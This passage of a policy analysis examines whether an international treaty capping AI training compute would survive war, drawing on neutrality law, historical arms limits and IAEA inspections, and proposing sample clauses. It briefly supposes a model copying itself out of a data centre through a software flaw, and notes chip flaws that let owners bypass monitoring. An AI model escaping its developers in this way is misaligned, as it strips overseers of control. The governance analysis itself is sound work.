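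Under one national position in CCDCOE's collection, neutrality law does not cover data sent through satellites, because the satellites are in outer space. Even if that is right, it would exempt only the transmission. The ground terminals, and the government money that paid for them, would still need a justification.

These services continued for years, so the governments that supported them evidently thought they were acting lawfully, but this does not show which rule they relied on. Most of these governments said little about neutrality and stressed Ukraine's right to defend itself. The German government said that its weapons deliveries supported that right and did not amount to collective self-defence. Russia objected that Western military support violated neutrality. The practice is also far from universal, as Tang quotes research finding that most of Asia, Africa and Central America remained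 strictly neutral.

### Helping the victim of an attack

Lawyers disagree about whether neutrality law lets a state favour the victim of aggression. Tang defends strict impartiality: every state outside the war must stay neutral unless the UN Charter requires otherwise or the state has a recognised excuse. The Charter bans force but does not specify how much help short of force an outsider may give. Tang also thinks governments are poor judges of who deserves weapons, and points to the arms and intelligence that outsiders gave the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen. Tang would allow one excuse, a proportionate collective countermeasure against a grave breach such as aggression, although the law on such measures is still developing.

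Under qualified neutrality, a state may favour the victim of clear aggression, especially if a veto prevents the Security Council from acting. The United States took this position in 1941, when it supplied Britain with arms before joining the Second World War. The doctrine fits support for Ukraine well, but critics note that few states have adopted it and that each decides for itself who the aggressor is. Some lawyers go further and regard neutrality as optional, so a state can decline to be neutral and support one side without joining the fighting.

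A newer argument starts from the victim's right of self-defence. A country that runs out of ammunition cannot use that right effectively if every potential supplier must refuse to resupply it. On this view, the 1907 rules have to be read together with the Charter, so they no longer forbid help for a state that has suffered an armed attack, and the supplier needs no separate excuse. But the exception covers only help for necessary and proportionate defence, and the duty not to supply the aggressor remains.

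The right of self-defence is closer to what Ukraine's supporters said than the law of countermeasures is. Countermeasures are also meant to be reversible, but a supplier cannot take back a shell that an army has fired or a trained model that it has copied. Critics object that a right to defend oneself does not include a right to other states' weapons. The 1907 Hague Conventions contain no exception for victims of aggression, and defenders of strict neutrality can add that states could have written one after 1945.

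The self-defence argument seems sound when most states agree on who attacked whom. It would be much weaker in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, where each would claim to be the victim. A neutral chipmaking country could then choose the side it preferred and call its exports support for self-defence. Such a country would be safer applying equal restrictions to both belligerents unless the Security Council decided otherwise.

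### Clashes with the model agreement

Article 17 of the International Law Commission's articles leaves the rights and duties of neutrality law unaffected. The Commission avoided the word "neutrals" because it was unclear whether it meant only formally neutral states or any state not fighting. The article therefore does not settle the dispute over helping victims of aggression.

The commentary adds that neutrality rights and duties "prevail" over those arising from the articles. This ranks neutrality above the Commission's rules on whether treaties survive a war, but not above every treaty that survives. A neutral state cannot answer a complaint merely by showing that the AI agreement is still in force, and a belligerent cannot cite Article 17 to show that neutrality overrides the agreement.

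The ordinary law of treaties is a better guide to whether an AI agreement overrides neutrality law, and the answer depends on which belligerents have joined the agreement. If both have joined, they have accepted its terms, and a later treaty generally prevails over an earlier one between states that are parties to both. If one belligerent has not joined, the parties cannot take away its rights under neutrality law without its consent.

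The model agreement includes no duty to share computing power, but countries that give up large training runs may ask for one in return. Under such a duty, a neutral government might owe computing time to a treaty party at war with an outsider. If the party's army used it, the government would arguably be supplying war material, and the outsider could complain despite the treaty. Limiting the duty to civilian work would avoid most of this problem, if the supplier could tell what the customer was running.

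Safety information is usually easier to share. A warning that a model has copied itself out of a data centre is not war material in any ordinary sense, and a neutral government can send it to both sides at once. The details could be more sensitive, because explaining the software flaw the model exploited might help one army attack the other's networks.

The chip register carries more risk. In the First World War, two Swiss colonels regularly passed their army's daily intelligence briefings to Germany and its allies. According to Tang, a Swiss military court found that this breached neutrality even if the advantage was only formal. Under an American naval manual, giving a belligerent information about its opponent's forces or operations is also inconsistent with neutrality. A neutral party that passed on the locations of a belligerent's military chip clusters would have trouble showing that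 its conduct was different.

Treaty controls on chip sales are the hardest to reconcile with the law of neutrality. If a treaty party were at war with a state outside the treaty, a neutral party following the MIRI draft's presumptions on chip sales would normally supply the treaty party and refuse the other state. The land convention, however, requires a neutral state's export restrictions to apply impartially to both sides.

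The neutral party has a reasonable defence, because its rule is based on treaty membership and predates the war. Tang quotes writers who think a neutral may keep existing differences in trade and that only unjustified discrimination is forbidden. The preamble to the naval convention also discourages neutrals from changing their rules during a war, unless experience shows that a change is needed to protect their own rights. The outsider can answer that it never agreed to the membership test, and that one army is getting chips while the other gets none. Tang's view that neutrality requires impartial effects as well as intentions would help the outsider.

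A neutral government's defence against a complaint of partiality is strongest when the sales are civilian and follow criteria published in peacetime. It is much weaker if the government tightens its controls on a state outside the treaty after fighting starts, or approves sales directly to the other side's army. Refusing chips to both belligerents would remove the complaint, but it would also cut off a treaty member that the outside state had attacked.

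## How restraint agreements and inspections fared in past wars

Governments have often ignored legal duties that ought to survive a war, and have sometimes kept to a limit for reasons that had little to do with law. Poison gas, battleships and submarines were each under international limits before a world war began. More recently, wars in Iran and Ukraine have tested inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

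### Poison gas in the First World War

In a declaration signed at The Hague in 1899, states agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. By 1915 Germany, France, Belgium and Britain had all accepted it. It bound them only in wars with one another, and it would stop applying if a state that had not accepted it joined either side.

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, Belgium, German troops released about 150 tons of chlorine from nearly 6,000 cylinders, and the wind carried it into trenches held by French and Algerian soldiers. A gap several kilometres wide opened in the line, but Germany had too few reserves nearby to exploit it. German officials argued that a cylinder is not a projectile and that France had used gas first. They were right on the first point, but they ignored the declaration's obvious purpose and a separate Hague rule against poison.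 The French had used only small amounts of tear gas.

Britain released chlorine at Loos five months later. By the end of the war, gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers and injured about a million more. The declaration had lapsed under its own terms when the United States, which never accepted it, entered the war in April 1917.

German commanders turned to poison gas because they wanted to break the stalemate in the trenches and were short of ordinary shells. Germany had the world's leading chemical industry, so they expected the Allies to be slow to respond in kind. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army on the Western Front, warned that the enemy would copy the use of gas and that the prevailing wind blew towards the German lines. Other commanders discounted the threat of retaliation, so it did not deter them.

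A cap on FLOP per training run has a weakness similar to that of the 1899 wording, because a state could split one large project into several runs and argue that each was legal.

### Gas after the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned all use of poison gas in war between its parties but left them free to make and store it.

Italy ratified the Protocol in 1928 without reservations. Ethiopia joined in 1935, within weeks of the Italian invasion that October. From December, Italian aircraft attacked Ethiopian soldiers and villages with mustard gas. Ethiopia had no gas of its own and few masks. Italy played down the attacks and argued that the Protocol did not rule out gas as a reprisal for atrocities. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, but it never cut off Italy's oil, and it lifted the sanctions in July 1936, after Italy had won.

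Japan signed the Geneva Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, so the treaty did not bind Japan when its army used tear gas, vomiting agents and mustard gas in China between 1937 and 1945. China had joined the Protocol but could not retaliate with gas. In June 1942 President Roosevelt threatened to retaliate if Japan kept using gas against China or any other ally. Japan almost never used gas against American troops. The United States did not join the Protocol until 1975, so the restraint between those two countries must have had another cause.

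In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany promised to observe the Protocol. Apart from a few isolated and disputed incidents, no army used gas on Europe's battlefields in the next six years, although the main powers made it in huge quantities. German factories produced about 12,000 tons of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything the Allies had.

Fear of retaliation is the best-supported explanation. Churchill warned publicly in May 1942 that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it against German cities. Hitler's advisers told him, wrongly, that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. To make such threats credible, armies had to keep gas near the front, which was dangerous. In December 1943, German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari. The ship was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in case the Allies needed to retaliate, and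 the leaking mustard killed dozens of servicemen and an unknown number of townspeople.

Gas also had military drawbacks. It slows an advancing army, whose soldiers must fight in masks and cross contaminated ground, so it suited neither Germany's fast campaigns of 1939 to 1941 nor the Allied advance of 1944. When Churchill asked his chiefs of staff in July 1944 to study a gas attack on Germany, they advised against it.

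Lack of preparation discouraged the use of gas mainly at the start of the war. Britain had small stocks in 1939, and Germany lacked masks for much of its population. By 1944 both had plenty of gas, so lack of preparation cannot explain why they didn't use it in the later years.

Law alone looks like a weak explanation. In 1940 British commanders planned to spray mustard gas on any German troops who landed on British beaches, even if Germany had not used gas first. Moral revulsion hardly explains German restraint either, since the same regime murdered millions of people in gas chambers. But the Protocol probably helped to make the threats work. As the economist Thomas Schelling later pointed out, enemies can both recognise "no gas" as a limit without talking to each other, but they would have to guess how much gas a looser limit allowed.

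The compute cap would draw a clear line, as the gas ban did, but the gas ban covered only use. While it held in Europe, governments on both sides developed and stockpiled as much gas as they wanted, so its success is poor evidence that states at war will obey limits on what they build.

### Battleship limits and their war clauses

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited warship building. The Washington Naval Treaty (text in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) capped the total tonnage of replacement battleships and other capital ships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

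Under Article XXII, a party in a war that "in its opinion" affected its naval defence could notify the others and suspend its obligations until hostilities ended. The parties still at peace would then consult about temporary changes. If they failed to agree, each could also suspend its obligations. All the parties would meet after the war.

Two obligations could not be suspended. Article XIII barred turning a ship marked for scrapping back into a warship. Article XVII barred a party at war from taking over a warship that its shipyards were building for another country, as Britain had done with two Turkish battleships in August 1914. Both were ways to gain a warship quickly. A new battleship took three years or more to build, so the negotiators could let parties suspend the main limits at the outbreak of war without much immediate effect.

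No government ever invoked Article XXII, because Japan ended the treaty in peacetime. Japanese naval officers resented being limited to 60% of the American and British figures, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice. Under Article XXIII, one party's notice ended the treaty for all five. Japan laid the keel of the *Yamato* in November 1937, after the limits had expired. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, whose true size American intelligence did not know for most of the war.

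The United States, Britain and France had meanwhile signed a weaker treaty in London in March 1936. It dropped the caps on total tonnage but kept limits on individual ships and required parties to exchange information about construction. In 1938 the parties raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons because Japan, now an outsider, refused to say how large its new ships were. Cheating was also possible because even a battleship's size could be hard to check from outside. Germany had accepted the original limit in an agreement with Britain, yet the *Bismarck*, which it declared at 35,000 tons, displaced more than 41,000.

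Article 24 of the London treaty let a party at war suspend "any or all" of its obligations, with no equivalent of the two Washington exceptions. Britain did so on 3 September 1939, the day it declared war on Germany. The US Department of State (1939) quoted the British note in a letter that month. France followed on 10 September (Bullitt, 1939, *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*). Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India had also done so by 21 September, according to a telegram of that date (US Department of State, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Bullitt)*).

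That telegram contained instructions for Ambassador William Bullitt to consult the French, because the treaty required prompt talks about which obligations each party might suspend. The next day Bullitt reported that he was telling the French foreign ministry the United States also intended to suspend obligations. On 2 October, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1939) gave notice that the United States was suspending all its obligations, citing the other parties' suspensions. The limits stopped binding the United States, which was still neutral, 29 days after the first notice and more than two years before it went to war.

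The suspension did little to change the war at sea. Britain had begun two 40,000-ton battleships in the summer of 1939 but stopped work that October to concentrate on ships it could finish sooner. A compute cap with the same suspension clause would work very differently, because a state that already had enough chips could finish a forbidden training run in less time than the parties took to exchange notices in 1939.

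### Submarines and the Dönitz judgment

The five powers that signed the Washington Naval Treaty signed the *Treaty relating to the Use of Submarines and Noxious Gases in Warfare* (1922) on the same day. It was meant to protect neutrals and noncombatants at sea and to stop gas warfare. France never ratified it, so it never took effect. States tried again with a protocol signed in London in November 1936. It barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship without first putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats did not normally count as a place of safety. Germany joined within weeks, and nearly 50 states had accepted the rule by 1939.

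The 1936 London Protocol generally barred submarines from sinking merchant ships before their passengers and crew were safe. It began to fail on 3 September 1939, the first day of the war between Britain and Germany, when the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than 100 people. The submarine's captain had disobeyed orders to follow the protocol, and Germany denied responsibility. But Germany relaxed those orders step by step over the following months, and in August 1940 it announced that it would sink ships on sight in a zone around Britain. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

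Obeying the rule put submarines at a disadvantage. A submarine depends on surprise and has little room for passengers, and one shell from an armed merchant ship could sink it on the surface. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, and Germany cited this as proof that the ships were part of the war effort. Britain also depended on imports, so Germany stood to gain much more from sinking its merchant ships than from using gas. Jeffrey Legro, an American political scientist, argued in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) that military culture mattered more than law or the balance of power. On his account, Germany's navy had long thought of submarines as raiders of merchant shipping, while neither country's army had much enthusiasm for gas.

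After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal tried Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy. The judges did not hold him guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships, but they found that sinking neutral merchant ships without warning in declared zones breached the 1936 protocol. The judges reasoned that the protocol's negotiators knew both sides had used such zones in the First World War, yet wrote no exception for them. A state defending the compute cap could make the same argument if the treaty had no war exception, since its negotiators would also know how governments behave in wartime.

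But the judges did not base any of Dönitz's ten-year sentence on his breaches of submarine law. They cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and evidence from the American admiral Chester Nimitz about the Pacific. The protocol was still law after six years of violations by all the main navies, but no one went to prison for breaking it.

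### Iran after the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Inspections in Iran have followed a similar course. Iran is still bound by its safeguards agreement with the IAEA under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but inspectors have lost most of their access. Israel, which is not a party to the treaty, attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States, which is, joined the attacks on 22 June. The agency stopped inspecting at once and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month because of the danger, according to the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (Grossi, 2025).

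Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency* reported that 221 of the 223 members present voted for it. The president signed it on 2 July. Grossi replied that a national law cannot create obligations for the agency and that the safeguards agreement remained in force.

Iran has not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty or claimed that war ended the agreement. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (2025) that the attacks had made normal verification "legally impossible and materially impracticable". He said the bombed sites were probably contaminated and that the threat of new strikes made it unsafe to send even Iranian technicians. This argument resembles a plea of *force majeure*. It was reasonable in the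 first months, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's own withdrawal supports it.

Iran and the IAEA reached a temporary compromise. The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors were back at many of the undamaged facilities by November 2025. In March, the IAEA (2026) said Iran had continued to let inspectors into undamaged facilities until the next war but had kept them out of the bombed ones.

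The new American and Israeli attack on 28 February 2026 ended this arrangement. All field inspections stopped, and the first visit afterwards, around the start of June, was to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. In June the IAEA (2026) said it had lost "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of where nuclear material is, for 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors should normally check such material every month.

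Peace talks did not restore access. In June, ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) described inspection as a key part of an interim deal between the United States and Iran. But on 24 June an Iranian deputy foreign minister said Iran would discuss the bombed sites only as part of a final agreement that ended all sanctions. On 9 September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) called the referral largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto sanctions.

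Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that, as of 19 November, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites and had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany quoted the IAEA's view that no technical obstacle remained. If that is right, Iran's claim that inspections are impossible has become much weaker.

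Iran's motives are harder to establish than its conduct. Safety explains the first withdrawal, but tying access to sanctions looks like bargaining. Iran may also be hiding what survived the strikes. IRAM Center's *Iran's Suspension of IAEA Cooperation is a Political Gamble* suggests that Iranian officials think openness would invite more strikes and secrecy deters them. According to RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, Iran claims that an agency report helped prompt the attacks. The agency's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards duties the day before the first Israeli strikes. The timing does not prove that the report caused the strikes, but a government that believes it did will be reluctant to let inspectors back.

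The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported in November that Iran refused even to discuss monitoring while it faced American threats. Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the 2025 strikes began, and the UN agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

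The AI register could fail in the same way if a belligerent acquired chips shortly before a war and inspectors never saw them. Returning inspectors could search for the chips and count them, as they could weigh uranium, but they would find it much harder to work out which models the belligerent had trained on them in the meantime.

### Inspectors at Zaporizhzhia

The IAEA has done much better at Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, where Russian forces seized Europe's largest nuclear power plant early in their 2022 invasion. Grossi crossed the front line with a team of experts on 1 September that year, and the agency has kept staff at the plant ever since. It also has teams at Ukraine's other nuclear plants, and by September 2025 it had sent 217 missions, involving 176 staff, to all the plants combined.

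The 37th team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with four members, arrived at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in November 2026 under Russian military escort, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti (2026). Days later, fighting reportedly cut the plant's last external power line, leaving its cooling systems dependent on diesel generators for the 28th time in the war. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reported that the agency had asked both armies for a local ceasefire so that engineers could repair the line, and that it had secured eight such ceasefires before. APA (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency, reported that the ninth had taken effect by 5 December.

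Both governments have reason to accept these experts, because a meltdown would harm people on both sides of the front. Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) noted that each also accuses the other of endangering the plant, and each may hope that neutral witnesses will support its account. The agency has not supported either one. Vesti reported that Grossi said the agency's technical mandate does not allow it to assign blame for strikes on the plant.

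The IAEA mission at Zaporizhzhia monitors the safety of six reactors, all of them shut down, and does not limit what either army can build. A belligerent might also admit a team that monitored a data centre for accidents, but the mission is weak evidence that it would admit inspectors who enforce a compute cap.

### Conditions that went with survival

| Case | Could others see a breach? | Could they answer in kind? | Military value of breaking the limit | Result |
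|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, Western Front, 1915 | Yes | Not at first | Seemed high | Collapsed |
| Gas, Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | No | High | Collapsed |
| Gas, China, 1937–45 | Yes | China could not | Useful | No restraint; Japan not bound |
| Gas, Europe, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Held |
| Battleship limits, 1939 | Partly | Yes, over several years | Low in the short term | Suspended lawfully |
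| Submarine rule, 1939–45 | Yes | Partly | High | Collapsed |
| Inspections in Iran, 2025–26 | Refusals, but not what they hid | No | Probably high | Mostly stopped |
| Experts at Zaporizhzhia, since 2022 | Yes | Not relevant | Low | Held |

Restraint held where a violation was easy to see and offered little military gain. Using gas in Europe also risked retaliation. Visibility alone did little to prevent violations, since everyone could see the gas attacks in Ethiopia and the sinking of merchant ships in the Atlantic.

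Eight cases are far too few to show which condition determined the outcome. Three of them come from the same war and involve many of the same governments. In Europe after 1939, all three conditions favoured restraint on gas, so nobody can separate their effects. Dramatic failures also attract more attention than duties that states keep performing. Baev, Gómez Triana and Marsh (2024) concluded in *The State of Arms Control* that states still largely adhered to international norms and treaties two years after Russia invaded Ukraine. They wrote before New START expired and five European states left the landmine treaty, and most of the states they had in mind were not fighting.

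AI training is hard to detect. Soldiers at Ypres knew about the chlorine within minutes, whereas a government might learn of a forbidden training run only after the enemy had used the model, if at all. A working chip register would narrow the search, but Iran's example suggests that a country under air attack would stop updating it.

Retaliation would also work less well than it did with gas. Churchill could threaten to make Germany suffer for a gas attack. If China exceeded the cap, the United States could train a larger model too, but this would not undo China's gain. Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to avoid damaging their reputations, which matters most if they still gain from trade. Two enemies will have stopped most trade with each other, so the pressure to comply would have to come from countries at peace.

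Military value is the hardest condition to judge. If larger models add little in a war of a few months, the cap could survive much as the gas ban did, because generals would have better uses for their chips. But armies already use AI to choose targets, and they have shown none of the reluctance that many officers felt about gas. Some of that reluctance came from experience, such as at Loos, where the wind blew British chlorine back over British trenches. A model that escaped its developers would be a comparable danger to its owner, but no government has yet suffered such a disaster, and one that is losing a war may take the risk.

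## Drafting limits that persist in war

In past wars, restraint depended mostly on what each side could see and what it stood to gain. Treaty drafters can remove the legal excuses for training a larger model and leave inspectors something to check afterwards, but they can't change how useful the model would be to an army. The International Law Commission's articles give priority to a treaty's own terms on armed conflict, so each sample clause below would replace a default rule. The clauses assume the monitoring body answers to a council of 15 states, as in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

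### Keeping the cap in force

> No Party shall under any circumstances, including armed conflict, conduct or permit training above the limit without the council's authorisation. All computation that goes into a model counts toward the limit, however many runs it is spread across. This duty binds armed forces and intelligence services. A breach by another State does not end it, and no reservation or declaration may restrict it.

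This continuity clause would settle most of the arguments an adviser now has to weigh. It explicitly covers armed conflict, whereas readers have to infer that the existing weapons bans do. Because it is designed for war, it should also prevail over the right to suspend a treaty in self-defence. The sentence on breaches replaces the Vienna Convention rule that one proven violation can release every party. The sentence on computation stops a state from splitting one large project into several runs that are each legal.

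A limit that persists in war binds an honest state even while its enemy cheats, and defence ministries will object to that more than to anything else in the treaty. A government can also disobey the limit. Ukraine's attempt to suspend the landmine treaty failed legally within five months, but reports that its forces were using mines continued.

### Delaying withdrawal

> Withdrawal takes effect 12 months after notice. If the withdrawing Party is then engaged in an armed conflict with another State, it remains bound until six months after active hostilities end. No Party may suspend this Agreement because of that conflict, except where the Agreement allows it.

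Deferring withdrawal until a war ends keeps a belligerent from waiting out its notice period during the fighting, and the clause's last sentence blocks the route that Ukraine tried. The clause covers only wars between states, so a decades-long campaign against insurgents would not stop a military power from withdrawing. The deferral lasts until hostilities end because a peace treaty may never be signed. The Korean War ended in an armistice in 1953, and the two sides have still not signed a peace treaty.

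A state that gave notice of withdrawal in good faith and was attacked in the eleventh month would remain bound by the treaty. Governments that foresee this may withdraw while they are at peace, as five of Russia's neighbours did from the landmine treaty.

### Is four months' notice enough?

Finke recommends four months' notice, based on how long data centres take to build. In the case he considers, a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a site for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. A party that gives notice when construction starts would be free to respond at these times:

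| Notice period | Outsider builds in 4 months | Outsider builds in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | As the site opens | 8 months before it opens |
| 12 months | 8 months after it opens | As the site opens |

Eight months is a serious delay, because Finke assumes that American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Four months is short by treaty standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites. But the party first has to notice the construction, and if that takes two months, a fast builder will be ready two months before the party is free.

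Construction times matter much less if war is the reason for leaving the treaty. Finke has in mind a limit about as high as one American data centre's contribution to a current frontier run, so an outsider would have to build something before it could compete. The model agreement's cap is far lower. On the assumptions behind its registration threshold, 100 H100 chips, which cost about $3 million in 2025, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in four months. A great power already has enough chips to reach that total within hours, so a longer notice period would only delay when it could lawfully start.

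A short notice period also helps a state that plans to attack, because that state chooses when the war starts. If Russia had joined an agreement with a four-month notice period, it could have given notice on 24 October 2021, as its troops gathered near Ukraine, and been free of the limits on 24 February 2022, the day it invaded. With a 12-month period, it would have had to announce its withdrawal in February 2021 to be free by the same day.

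Under a one-year notice period, however, a state that fears an attack has to give notice a year before a war that may never come. A four-month period would let it wait until the danger was clearer, and might therefore lead to fewer unnecessary withdrawals.

Four months looks reasonable for the case Finke describes but too short for war. Drafters could set the period at four months if the monitoring body confirms that an outsider is building the capacity to exceed the cap, and at 12 months for any other reason. The delay for states at war would apply to both periods. The weak point is the confirmation, because the body cannot inspect a state that has not joined.

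### Sorting the duties into tiers

> (a) No Party may suspend the limit on training or its duty to keep the register up to date.
>
> (b) A belligerent may suspend routine data exchange, and entry by enemy nationals, seven days after giving notice.
>
> (c) During an armed conflict between States, every Party shall report any loss of control over a model within 24 hours. It shall allow chip sales to a belligerent only if the buyer registers the chips with the monitoring body, whether or not the buyer's State is a Party.
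>
> (d) These duties are separable. Performing one does not waive any right concerning another.

The tiers roughly follow the earlier ranking of duties by how hard it would be to repair their loss. Paragraph (d) lets a state exclude inspectors without suspending the cap. It also lets a state keep cooperating without losing its right to suspend.

A belligerent will not want to send an up-to-date register to a body its enemy may have penetrated. It could instead keep the register at home and send only a cryptographic fingerprint each month, a short code computed from the register. The code would reveal no locations. If the government later altered the register, the code would no longer match it, but a match could not show that the original register was accurate.

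On the first day of a war, governments will probably suspend every limit that paragraph (b) allows them to, much as Britain suspended the 1936 naval limits on the day it declared war. Drafters should therefore include in that paragraph only limits they are willing to lose in wartime.

Paragraph (c) contains the duties that become stricter when war begins. The rule on sales treats members and non-members alike, which should answer most complaints under neutrality law. Its drawback is that an aggressor could buy chips by agreeing to register them, so a party at peace should remain free to refuse sales to both sides. The warning duty will fail if a government would rather hide an accident than admit it to an enemy.

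War might also call for lower training thresholds. *A Tentative Draft* lets the agency's director-general change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. In wartime, the director-general should only be able to lower the thresholds, and any change should apply equally to every party, or belligerents will accuse the director-general of taking sides.

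### A safe harbour for a state under attack

> A Party under armed attack may immediately conceal or move its chips, close an endangered site, and use any model it lawfully holds. It shall report each measure to the monitoring body within 72 hours, with reasons. Each measure lapses after 90 days unless the Party reports again. This Article does not permit training above the limit.

Both sides in a war will claim to be the victim, and the Security Council may never decide which one is. The safe harbour therefore includes only measures that would be tolerable even if the aggressor took them. If both the United States and China hid their data centres, inspectors would have a harder job after the war, but neither country would have gained a forbidden model.

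The 72-hour deadline is realistic for a government already reporting to the UN that it is acting in self-defence. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a faster first response, giving a party 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain itself.

A state could abuse the clause by moving chips into an undeclared cluster and renewing the same report every 90 days. The clause would give a small country certainty that it could hide its chips on the first night of a war without anyone accusing it of leaving the treaty, though the country might complain that it gains little because humanitarian law already lets it protect its data centres.

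### When the enemy has not joined

> The limit applies even if a State outside this Agreement attacks a Party. The council shall meet within 72 hours of a Party's request. If the monitoring body finds that the Party's enemy has trained, or is about to train, a model above the limit, two-thirds of the council members outside the conflict may authorise one supervised training run of a stated size for a stated defensive purpose.

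This clause would require the other parties to respond to the victim within days, whereas Ukraine says it was left without an answer. States outside the war would decide, rather than the government that wants the larger model.

*A Tentative Draft* has a similar procedure for peaceful work. Two-thirds of its council may authorise supervised runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for activities judged safe, such as medical technology. Extending it to defence would be a big step, because a tool that finds flaws in one's own networks can also find them in other people's. If one member of the council were at war, ten of the other fourteen would have to agree, and none would have a veto.

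This exception is a serious loophole in the cap. A great power with many allies might win ten votes for the kind of system the agreement is meant to prevent, and it would still have the model after the war. A small country might win the vote but have too few chips to use the permission in time. If a neutral party lent it computing power, the attacker could accuse that party of breaching neutrality. The finding about the enemy would rest largely on intelligence from member states, including the one asking for permission.

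The clause would also apply in scenario A if one party could show that the other had broken the cap. Without some exception of this kind, the continuity clause would require a government to keep to the cap even if that meant losing a war to a party proven to have broken it, and few governments would comply.

### Inspection during the war

> During an armed conflict, only nationals of States not party to the conflict shall inspect belligerents. On joining, each Party shall approve at least 50 inspectors from at least ten States, and it may later reject an individual only for misconduct. Inspectors shall report only to the monitoring body. Where entry is unsafe, sealed instruments shall keep recording until inspectors can return.

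The draft by Scher and colleagues requires both the inspected state and the state requesting a challenge inspection to approve the inspectors. Enemies would not agree on names during a war, so the sample clause has each party approve a list of inspectors in peacetime. Neutral inspectors still need the host state's consent in practice, and Iran has refused it for its bombed nuclear sites.

Remote monitoring can replace only part of the work of on-site inspectors. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners bypass the monitoring. Until the technology matures, they expect that inspectors would have to stay on site or owners would have to switch the chips off.

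Satellites can spot large data centres by their size, heat and power lines. Scher and colleagues describe these signs for sites with more than 10,000 H100s. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the cap in about 12 days, and its chips would draw 0.7 megawatts, which a couple of diesel generators could supply. Satellites would therefore help detect a very large wartime project but would probably miss a smaller breach.

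### Resuming after the war

> Duties that a Party suspended because of an armed conflict resume automatically once 30 days have passed without active hostilities. Within the next 90 days, each belligerent shall open its full register to inspectors, account for how it used each registered cluster, and delete every model it trained above the limit without authorisation.

The sample clause adds a duty to delete and sets a date for resumption, which the Commission's articles leave open. With a date set, a government cannot delay resumption just by refusing to negotiate.

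Thirty days after fighting stops may be too soon to resume some duties. Iran let inspectors back into its undamaged nuclear sites after the 2025 war and came under attack again in February 2026. A government that fears another attack will not want to reveal where its data centres are in the first month. Drafters could have the cap and the register updates resume first, and delay disclosure of locations for six months.

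The deletion duty is the weakest part of the clause because inspectors can watch technicians erase a file but cannot prove that no copy exists. An amnesty for models declared within the 90 days might lead states to disclose some of them, but it would also reward states that broke the cap.

### Building the commitment into the technology

A belligerent can ignore a treaty's text, so some proposals would enforce the treaty through control of the chips. Scher and colleagues mention three ways to deter withdrawal, though their draft adopts none. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters to shut them down permanently. Manufacturers could fit chips with locks so that each chip runs only while several parties keep approving its licence. Or states could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement.

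It is hard to imagine a state at war leaving its enemy with a kill switch for its AI chips. Each side would expect the other to use the switch in the first hour, and might strike first to prevent it. Requiring chips to have a renewable licence to run could be safer. If renewal needed approval from, say, five of nine states, neither enemy could block it alone. But a lapsed licence would also stop chips that serve hospitals and banks.

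A milder lock would slow the connections between chips when the licence lapsed. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. The slowed chips could still run existing models but could not easily train a large new one.

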